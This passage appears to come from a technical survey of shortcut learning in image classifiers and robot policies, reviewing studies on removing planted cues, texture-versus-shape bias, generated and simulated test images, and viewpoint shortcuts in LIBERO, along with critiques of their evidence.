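Lubana and colleagues found no straight path of low loss between networks trained with boxes and networks trained without them. Curved paths had low loss only on the type of data used to find them. The researchers then fine-tuned the box-trained networks on images without boxes for 100 passes through the data. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the network stayed connected to its starting point by a straight path of low loss and responded to the altered test images much as before. With a large learning rate, a barrier of high loss appeared on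 that path, and the network became clearly less sensitive to the box.

Using a large learning rate isn't a good solution when clean data are scarce, because it erases much of what the network had learned. When Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned this way on only 2,500 clean images, accuracy on photographs without a box was often poor. A network trained from scratch on those images reached 47.5%, compared with about 76% for ordinary fine-tuning in the table.

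Fine-tuning also changed the mechanism when every original training image had a box, even with a small learning rate. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network has learned nothing about the photographs themselves, so it has to learn something new to classify images without boxes. With a medium learning rate, 83.4% of the fine-tuned network's answers matched the box on random photographs when 60% of the original images had boxes, but only 46.6% did when 90% had boxes. With a small learning rate, the figure stayed at about 90%. The network trained with more boxes had presumably learned less about the photographs, which may also explain why it depended less on the box after fine-tuning at the medium rate.

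### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier on the straight path means a different mechanism, one can try to change the mechanism by creating a barrier. Connectivity-based fine-tuning starts from the box-trained network, with weights θ_C, and looks for new weights θ that minimise the sum of three terms:

L_total = L_clean + L_barrier + L_inv / K

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the 2,500 clean images. It keeps the network accurate on photographs without a cue.

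The second term pushes θ away from the old solution:

L_barrier = average over t of | 1 − L(D_C; θ(t)) |

D_C is the original data with the cue, and θ(t) is a random point on the straight path between θ and θ_C. The term is smallest when the loss at such points equals 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right class. Without this target, training could increase the loss on the path without limit.

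A barrier only forces the new network to be different, and the third term specifies how. For each class k, it compares the average activity in the network's second-to-last layer on images with the cue and on images without it:

L_inv = sum over k of ‖ mean activity on D_C, class k − mean activity on clean data, class k ‖²

If the averages match, the final layer receives much the same input for a plane with a box as for a plane without one. The method compares class averages, so it doesn't need counterfactual pairs, but somebody has to know which images are free of the cue.

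On CIFAR-10 the method nearly eliminated the dependence. With boxes on 60% of the original images, accuracy stayed between 71.5% and 74.1% whether the box was missing, right or random. On CIFAR-100 the method only weakened the dependence. At 60%, accuracy was 42.7% without a box and 65.0% with the right one. At 90%, these figures were 28.5% and 72.9%, and 46.0% of answers still matched the box on random photographs.

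Lubana and colleagues also removed each of the two added terms in turn. Without the barrier term, the CIFAR-100 network still relied almost entirely on the box. Its accuracy was 99.8% with the right box and 17.5% when the box was random. Without the invariance term, the Dominoes network (with garments on 80% of the original images) scored 71.3% on photographs alone but only 20.1% when the right garment accompanied them. They interpret this as a reversed cue, since a network can also create a barrier by answering against the class the garment indicates.

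The results with random garments cast doubt on this interpretation. Random garments usually match a wrong class, so a network that avoided the garment's class should score much higher with them than with the right garments. The fine-tuned network scored 22.2%, about the same as with the right garments. The mere presence of a garment seems to have disrupted its answers. Even a network trained from scratch on clean Dominoes images, which contain no garments, fell from 48.5% to 31% when either kind of garment appeared. The invariance term is still worth having, but mainly because it keeps an unfamiliar object from disrupting the network's answers.

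A planted box is a convenient cue because the network learns it easily and a program can move it without changing anything else. Natural cues are less convenient, and Lubana and colleagues leave them to future work. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained networks to detect one object in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined, while controlling how often a second object appeared with it. For 5 of 13 pairs of objects, even a nearly perfect correlation caused little or no loss of accuracy on balanced photographs, so there was little dependence to remove.

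Where dependence did exist in COCO, it was hard to remove. A network found 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when there was no person. Plumb and colleagues found 29 such patterns in a network trained on the full collection and retrained its last layer on edited photographs that broke the correlations. The average gap in accuracy between pictures with and without the accompanying object shrank by 14% where the target object was present and by 28% where it was absent. This result agrees with Lubana and colleagues' finding that dependence can persist after retraining, but the experiment didn't test fine-tuning on cue-free photographs.

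### Encoding a cue and using it

Retraining only the last layer makes sense if the earlier layers already capture the necessary information. In a typical image classifier, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer gives each feature a weight for each class. A network encodes a cue if one can recover the cue from its features, and it uses the cue if changing the cue changes its output. It can encode the core feature well but give it too little weight.

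In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on Waterbirds pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. When the correlation in training was perfect, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks could recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced pictures, but the original backgrounds caused them to misclassify many of the birds in the worst group.

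These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned something about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining on their own Dominoes images, which had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the simple cue and a harder image below as the core feature. When the cue and the label were perfectly correlated in training, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. A new linear classifier trained on their features could still recover the core feature with high accuracy when the lower image showed another digit or a garment. When it showed a car or truck, this worked only if the correlation in training was below 100%.

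They used a new classifier because blacking out the top digit would have been a poor test. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network might treat an empty space as a 1 and keep relying on the cue.

Deep Feature Reweighting discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. It repeats this on ten random balanced subsets, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averages the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI, where negation words were the cue. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

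Last-layer retraining did far worse in Lubana and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because their retraining images contained no boxes. Kirichenko and colleagues' balanced set contains the cue in both helpful and misleading positions. Without misleading boxes, retraining doesn't penalize the last layer for relying on box-related features.

This still doesn't explain why accuracy rose from 71.6% to 95.1% when the right box appeared. The new last layer had never been trained on a box, so the box could only have helped if the earlier layers produced similar features for a plane and for the box that stood for "plane". In that case the network encodes the cue and the core feature together, and reweighting may not be able to separate them.

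Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found signs of such mixing in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They applied Deep Feature Reweighting to photographs of skin lesions, in which nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group before retraining, rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. The new last layer gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Some discarded neurons had responded mainly to the patch or the image's edges, and some retained neurons responded only to the lesion. But other retained neurons responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one.

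The evidence for these neurons comes from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neuron responds to. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate. A neuron's response to the patch also doesn't show how much the patch changes the final answer.

### Counterexamples approved by a teacher

Both remedies so far require knowing the cue, or at least having data without it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, find the cue by exploiting the network's own weaknesses. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) In their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, a generative model alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If the classifier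 stops answering "smiling" because a copyright tag has faded, but the face still smiles, the teacher rejects the new answer. The altered image is added to the training data with the label "smiling", and the classifier is retrained. The process can run for several rounds.

Held-out images may contain the same spurious cue, so Bender and colleagues choose the best round by counting how many alterations the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

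The method was tested on five tasks with small datasets, mostly of 1,000 images. The cues were the brightness of the background behind a square, a copyright tag on pictures of faces, gender in a task of recognizing blond hair, the hospital a tissue sample came from, and the size of follicles in rat ovaries. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations of class and cue.

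| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond hair | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Random generated variations | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC, a penalty on sensitivity to a known cue | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

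The new method came first on four tasks and second on the tissue samples. Bender and colleagues say it outperformed reweighting partly because the rare groups contain too few images to represent all the variety within them. The generator can add images to those groups, even to one that is empty.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network, trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. Anyone who has such a network could use it instead of the faulty one. The results show what good feedback can achieve, but not how well a human would do on realistic images, because different teachers were compared only on the square dataset. On that dataset, a human improved the classifier, as did an automatic teacher with access to the core feature's location in the image.

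The same comparison included a teacher that gave random verdicts, to check that the benefit came from the feedback and not just from extra images. The classifier fell to chance level with this teacher, and Bender and colleagues conclude that the teacher's knowledge is responsible for the improvement. However, a random teacher also adds wrongly labelled images, which can ruin a classifier by themselves. The second row of the table is a cleaner test of extra data. It shows the results of varying images with the same generative model but without any feedback, which helped on only two of the five tasks, both times much less than the full method.

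Even that comparison changes two things at once, because the random variations do not target the classifier's weaknesses. A teacher that always kept the original label would be a useful further control. If a classifier depends heavily on the cue, most alterations that change its prediction will change only the cue, so the original label would usually still be correct.

### Testing with a different kind of edit

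Edited images, like generated ones, can introduce new cues. For example, covering people with grey boxes could break the link between people and tennis rackets, but if every picture with a box contained a racket, the network could learn to predict a racket from the box. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by also covering rackets in pictures that keep their people, so that a box is equally common with and without a racket. They add people and rackets to other pictures in the same balanced way.

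The edited pictures also have to be added in the right proportions. Suppose a person appears in 90 of 100 pictures with a racket and 10 of 100 without. An earlier method added a copy of each picture that showed either object, with one object removed at random. By Plumb and colleagues' count, this would turn the 200 pictures into 310, with a racket in 62% of those that show a person and 33% of those that don't. Their own method makes both figures 50%.

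They also hold that a network should not be judged on the type of counterfactual it was trained on, because it can easily do well on that type, for instance by using the edit's artefacts, while still depending on the cue. They had trained their own networks on grey boxes, so when they measured how often removing an object changed the answer, they used a different edit, which fills the gap with a plausible background. For the same reason, they measured accuracy only on unedited photographs. Lubana and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, since ordinary fine-tuning looked best on cue-free images, the kind it had used, but failed when the box cue moved.

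Le and colleagues' experiment with skin images shows how the rule can matter. No malignant lesion had a patch, so they pasted patches onto malignant images, both in the set for retraining the last layer and in the test set. Before retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions was 65.0% with a pasted patch and 64.4% without, although a network that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse on the images with patches. After retraining, accuracy was 98.6% with a pasted patch and 85.8% without. The last layer may have learned that a pasted patch means "malignant", because all the benign lesions with patches in the retraining set had real ones.

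The rule is hard to follow when the natural data lack a whole group. In their skin lesion experiment, Plumb and colleagues found too few malignant images with patches for a reliable test, so they used edited ones. They cautioned that this may have influenced two of their four measures.

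## Object recognition with texture, background and pose varied separately

Plumb and colleagues could cover a tennis racket with a grey box because someone had already drawn its outline. An elephant's texture can't be covered separately, because covering the skin covers the whole elephant. To find out whether a network recognises elephants by texture or by shape, researchers have to build images in which the two conflict.

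### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. They took ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes of photographs, and repainted each photograph once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. The method, AdaIN, passes the photograph and the painting through an image network and adjusts each feature channel of the photograph:

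new feature = σ_painting × (feature − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

Here μ and σ are the channel's average and spread over the image. Another network turns the adjusted features back into an image. The averages and spreads carry much of the surface pattern, while the places where a channel is active carry the layout. The elephant therefore mostly keeps its shape but loses its skin texture. The painting is unrelated to the class, so the new texture doesn't predict the label.

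To check that this removed the local information, Geirhos and colleagues used networks that examine only small squares of a picture and add up the evidence from each. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% of stylised ones after training on stylised images. Random guessing would score 0.5%, so a little local information remains after stylisation. A ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, fell from 92.9% to 79.0%.

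They then tested which feature decides the answer when the two disagree. The cue-conflict test has 1,280 pictures in 16 everyday categories, each combining the form of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 22.1%, and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 81%.

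Geirhos and colleagues made the test pictures with a different, slower kind of style transfer, which guards against a network that has merely adapted to AdaIN. The network could still have adapted to repainted pictures in general, so they also filled plain silhouettes with textures, without style transfer. The network trained on stylised pictures again gave more shape answers than the ordinary one. All the ordinary networks had a weaker texture bias on these silhouettes than on the style-transfer pictures, so the size of the bias depends on how the pictures are made.

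Training only on stylised pictures hurt performance, but mixing them with the originals prevented most of the loss. The shape-bias figures below come from *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021), and the rest come from Geirhos and colleagues. Corruption error measures mistakes on photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar distortions, and lower is better.

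| Training data for ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4 | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 34.7 | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | – | 76.7 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to reliance on shape, because noise and snow disturb a surface more than an outline. The table gives only weak support for this. The network with by far the highest shape bias has a slightly worse corruption error than the ordinary one. It does better on ten of the fifteen corruptions, but much worse on changes in brightness and some kinds of blur. The most robust network has a shape bias of only 35%. Variety in the training pictures may explain its robustness better than a preference for shape does.

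A shape bias of 35% is to be expected from mixing, because texture is still a useful cue to the right class in the ordinary half of the training pictures.

Further training on ImageNet alone raised accuracy to the highest figure in the table but lost about 60% of the gain in robustness. It may well have restored reliance on the old cue too. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes a network trained only on stylised pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, 79.7% of its answers in the conflict test followed texture, slightly more than for a network that had never seen a stylised picture. Fine-tuning on data in which the cue works had brought the dependence back. Lubana and colleagues found that the dependence can also persist after fine-tuning on data without the cue.

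### Does the conflict test measure reliance on texture?

Elephants have wrinkled skin wherever they are, so texture is not a spurious cue in the way that a copyright tag is. The objection to texture is that networks supposedly rely on it too much, and the evidence for this came largely from the conflict test.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the test pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks (the type that includes ResNet-50) could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. When they could choose only from preselected classes, as in the original test, the figures were 20% and 30%. By the formula above, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all classes allowed and 40% with the preselected ones. The ratio also doesn't show how much a network recognises,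 so one that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the pictures used. The transferred "texture" includes colours and bits of outline, and covers the background as well as the object, so the picture contains more evidence for the texture class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

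They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove shape, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. To remove texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that keeps edges, and to remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

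| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But their comparison between shape and texture is only fair if shuffling damages shape as much as smoothing damages texture. In their measurements, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left 18% of the original shape score, while smoothing left 52% of the texture score. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which they list among the limitations.

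Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features, independent of the networks under test, and calculated how well the categories separate:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

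They then compared blur, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape. When both damaged the picture equally, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This reverses the ranking Burgert and colleagues found.

This doesn't settle the matter either, because Jiang and colleagues replaced both alterations as well as matching their strength, and the reversal could come from the new alterations or from the matching. Blur also removes edges. One of their two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value under blur, while warping left both measures of texture above 80%. The older results suggest that the loss of edges matters. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which could not learn from texture, had a much higher error under out-of-focus blur than the ordinary network (88.8 against 74.7). Part of that difference reflects its lower accuracy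 on clean photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the network also relied on sharp edges. If sensitivity to blur were used to measure reliance on texture, this network would wrongly count as more texture-dependent than the ordinary one.

Burgert and colleagues therefore narrow the original interpretation without overturning it. A standard ResNet-50 gives mostly texture answers when texture and shape conflict, and training on Stylized-ImageNet changes that. But this doesn't show that the network ignores shape in ordinary photographs, where the two don't conflict. Relying less on texture also isn't always better. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing away texture greatly reduced its accuracy, presumably because surface pattern is much of what distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

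### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so it can't give an object one texture and leave its surroundings alone. Sauer and Geiger built a generator with a separate part for each factor. One part produces a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Another produces a sheet of texture f, and the third a background b. A fixed formula combines them at each pixel:

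picture = m × f + (1 − m) × b

Each part starts as a copy of BigGAN, an existing network that generates a picture of any ImageNet class. In training, all three parts receive the same class and random numbers as an unchanged BigGAN, and their combined picture has to resemble BigGAN's. Extra penalties train each part for its own role. The shape part passes its output through a network that finds the most conspicuous object and produces a mask of it, and a penalty pushes each pixel of the mask towards 0 or 1. The texture part has to match a grid of patches taken from the object. The background part is penalised for anything conspicuous, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears during training.

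After training, each part can be given a different class. For example, an image might combine the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background. With 1,000 classes for each of the three parts, there are a billion possible combinations.

Sauer and Geiger first tried the method on handwritten digits. In the hardest version, the digit's shape, its texture and the background texture all indicated the label in training, but only the shape did in testing. A classifier trained on the original pictures scored 10.1%, which is chance level. Adding generated pictures with the same combinations of shape and textures left accuracy at 10.4%, whereas adding pictures with new combinations, which broke the correlation, raised it to 85.7%. In two versions with coloured digits, adding pictures with new combinations gave 95.1% and 89.0%.

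The ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. It has three output layers, or heads, on top of shared earlier layers. On generated pictures, one head learns to predict the class used for the shape, another the class used for the texture, and the third the class used for the background. The final prediction averages the log-probabilities from all three heads.

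The shape head had a shape bias of 54.8%, compared with 16.7% for the texture head and 22.9% for the background head. The average of the three heads had an accuracy of 74.0% on ImageNet, down from 76.1%. Because that average includes a head trained to follow texture, it is not evidence that a classifier which favours shape reaches 74.0%.

The background results are easier to interpret. A smaller test with nine broad classes compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. The difference measures how much a model depends on the background.

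| Training data | Original pictures (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 89.2 | 73.1 | 63.7 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 94.7 | 85.9 | 78.5 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet and generated combinations | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |
| Random backgrounds only | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 0.2 |

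The generated combinations reduced the dependence on the background by a little over half. However, the accuracy gap shrank by four points, of which 2.8 came from lower accuracy on helpful backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. A smaller gap can therefore reflect the lost benefit of the cue more than better object recognition.

Stylized-ImageNet did not reduce the gap at all. As in the maze game, randomising one cue left another in use.

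The method assumes an image with one main object in front of a separate background, which rules out many street scenes and most medical scans. Sauer and Geiger also say that their images aren't good enough to improve accuracy on ImageNet, though better generators could change that. Later researchers have used diffusion models to make training images.

### Turning one object in a simulator

Unlike these two methods, a simulator can hold the object exactly constant. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing tool built on Blender, a free 3D graphics program. The user supplies 3D models of objects and a set of environments, and chooses which settings may vary, such as position, rotation, distance, background or surface. The tool renders the combinations, runs the classifier on each image and records its predictions. Because each pixel of the object can be traced to a point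 on the 3D model, the tool can also map accuracy onto the object's surface.

Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 3D models of 16 kinds of object. Accuracy varied widely with the background, and on a grey pier it was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They then rendered a coffee mug in all 408 of their environments. The network recognised the mug best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst in buildings and cities. If it had learned to associate mugs with kitchens and desks, it should have done best indoors. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter seems to be the main problem. A classifier's accuracy can therefore depend on the background even when the classifier doesn't use it as a spurious cue, so a controlled evaluation has to examine which backgrounds cause the errors.

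To test texture, they covered objects with the skins of seven animals, including zebra, crocodile and elephant. On pictures that the network had classified correctly with the normal surface, accuracy fell by 90–95%, and the answers matched the skin more often than the object. Because the skins covered only the object, Burgert and colleagues' complaint about background texture in the conflict test doesn't apply here. The exception was a pitcher, which the network most often called a vase whatever its skin, perhaps because vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that texture didn't help identify them.

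When the objects were rotated, the network recognised the mug less often if its inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the network was relying on coffee as a cue, because the mugs in ImageNet's "coffee mug" photographs usually contain it. To test this, they filled the rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and kept everything else the same. The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, while water shifted the answers towards "bucket" and milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One person went from the suspicion to this result in less than a day.

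Leclerc and colleagues used their renderings only to diagnose networks and did not retrain any on them, so *3DB* does not show whether training on mugs filled with random liquids would remove the dependence on coffee.

They checked whether the simulated failures also occur in real life. They obtained a 3D model of a real studio and matched physical objects with 3D models, some of them from a scanner. For each object, they chose five renderings that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They then arranged the real object to match each rendering, using a phone app to help align it, and photographed it. In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. If its results on the two were unrelated, they would have agreed 50% of the time, because half the chosen renderings were failures. Results agreed less often for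 metal objects such as the hammer, possibly because their reflections are hard to simulate.

This is good evidence for the findings about pose and position, the two factors that varied in the studio. The check did not include animal skins, liquids or the 408 environments, so the findings about those depend on the simulation.

### Training on pictures from a game engine

*PUG* (2023), a set of datasets from researchers at Meta, extends this kind of control to training. They rendered the pictures in Unreal Engine, which game studios and film-makers use for realistic graphics. The dataset PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 surface textures and 4 camera angles, or 215,040 pictures. Every animal appears equally often in every background, so in the full set the background is uncorrelated with the animal.

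The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on parts of this set and tested them on the rest. A network trained with 50 backgrounds recognised 80% of the animals against the other 14, although it scored above 99% on its training pictures. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower. A network therefore needs many training backgrounds to recognise animals against new ones, even when the 3D models are the same and animal and background are uncorrelated.

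They also let a few animals appear in all 64 backgrounds while the others stayed in 50, and accuracy fell. A likely reason is that this created a spurious correlation. If only ten animals appear in the 14 extra backgrounds during training, those backgrounds indicate one of the ten, but the test puts the other 60 there too. This explanation is at best partial, because training on all the textures for at least ten animals improved accuracy on the rest.

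Another dataset, PUG: AR4T, contains about 250,000 rendered pictures with captions that describe objects and their relations. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on it. On ARO, where the model has to choose between a correct and a scrambled caption for a real photograph, the average score rose from 57.3% to 65.4%. On their own rendered test, where the model has to identify whether an animal is on the left or the right, accuracy went from 49.8% to 50.8% (guessing gives 50%). With two animals in the picture, accuracy didn't improve, and a training set of a million pictures made no difference.

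The gain on ARO is weak evidence of better image understanding, because a model can often pick the right caption without the picture. For example, it can choose "the horse eating the grass" over "the grass eating the horse" because only the first makes sense. Fine-tuning improved the score on a benchmark that contains this cue, but the model still could not tell left from right.

### The gap between rendered and real pictures

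*PUG* used Unreal Engine to render 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, varying one factor at a time. The engine's graphics are realistic, but networks trained on photographs still do badly on them. A ResNet-50 with 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs scored 29.5% when the background varied, 27.0% when the texture varied and 13.6% when the lighting varied. The drop from 81.5% also includes the effect of rendering, so these figures do not show how much the background or the lighting matters. Some of the 3D models came from a public website and vary considerably in quality.

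Networks can be more or less accurate on renderings than on photographs of the same class. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects in easy poses on a plain white background and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. It recognised every rendering of the baseball, compared with 66% of baseball photographs, but only 13.4% of renderings of the mug, compared with 42% of mug photographs. A rendering removes the clutter that makes photographs hard to recognise, but the rendered object may not be typical of its class.

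When diagnosing a network, one can avoid much of this problem by comparing renderings with each other. If the same program renders a mug with coffee and a mug with milk, the graphics quality is the same in both, so a change in the network's answer must come from the liquid. The gap between renderings and photographs matters more in training. PUG: Animals trained and tested its networks inside the engine, so the 80% accuracy on new backgrounds doesn't show how well they would do on photographs. Sauer and Geiger did test on photographs, and they attribute the remaining dependence on the background partly to the difference between generated and real images. The network may have learned to distinguish the two and kept using the background in real images.

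## Robot policies that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

Many robot policies receive a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", along with camera images, and the right movement depends on both. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network pretrained on images and text and add a part that outputs movements of the arm and gripper. They learn by imitating recordings of people steering the robot through a task many times. Training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded movements from the camera images and the instruction. If all the recordings from one camera position show the same task, the view alone predicts the movement, and the policy can ignore the instruction.

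Researchers often study this problem in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves bowls and other household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The standard test uses the same tasks and scenes as the training data. Two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, complete 94% and 97% of these test runs.

### A million recordings from many small collections

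*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. It combines sub-datasets that different groups recorded with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Most contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

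To measure how scattered the collection is, they used pretrained image networks to turn the first picture of each recording into a list of numbers. Diversity is the spread within one sub-dataset D:

diversity(D) = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²), over pairs of pictures u, v from D

If all the pictures are identical, every term is 1 and so is the diversity. The more the pictures differ, the higher it gets. The number t sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar. Disparity is the distance between sub-datasets:

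disparity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²), over pairs u, v from different sub-datasets

Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than ordinary photo collections. The disparity was low when t was small, because tabletops look much alike, and high when t was large, because pictures from different sub-datasets rarely match closely.

Xing and colleagues also give a formula for how strongly the viewpoint v and the task u are linked. It assumes two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, with task and viewpoint independent within each. H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and I is the information that one variable gives about the other:

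2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of four entropies, one for task and one for viewpoint in each of the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the ratio is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the ratio is one third.

They conclude that diversity weakens the spurious correlation. But I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from. A better explanation of why diversity helps is that the viewpoint no longer identifies a single task. The policy has to read the instruction to choose among the four tasks, and then it no longer needs the viewpoint.

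A second formula gives an upper limit on the ratio, and this limit falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. The proof only works if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both. Suppose task A and viewpoint A each make up 95% of one sub-dataset and 5% of the other, with task B and viewpoint B making up the rest. The overlap is complete, so the limit is zero. But task and viewpoint still match in about 90% of the recordings, so overlap helps only if the shared combinations are common enough.

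### Swapping the viewpoints in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on the LIBERO suite in which every task is to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, which the instruction describes. They removed a second bowl from the scene so that only the target bowl was in view. They replayed each task's 50 demonstrations from four random camera angles, which gave 200 per task.

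Half of each training set paired some bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired different positions with a different range. The out-of-distribution test swapped the pairings. The researchers reported a shortcut score as well as the success rate. People watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly made the movement paired with that viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

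They varied diversity by changing the width of each range of angles and the number of bowl positions per half (one to five). They varied disparity by changing the distance between the centres of the two ranges, and by interleaving the bowl positions or keeping them apart. They tested three policies, fine-tuning π0 and training MiniVLA and Diffusion Policy from scratch. Diffusion Policy receives no instruction.

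With low diversity or high disparity, all three policies followed the viewpoint and never succeeded on the swapped pairings. More diversity or less disparity generally raised the success rate above zero, and the policies stopped making the wrong movement before they began making the right one. The researchers chose the angles separately for each policy to capture this transition, so the results show which changes help, but not how common the failure is or which policy is most prone to it.

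*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two tasks and compared several policies at the same settings. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 succeeded in 70% of trials with the training pairings and in none with the swapped ones. In 99% of the swapped trials, the gripper closed nearer to where the bowl would have been in training. MiniVLA's success rate fell from 50% to 0%, and it went to the wrong place every time.

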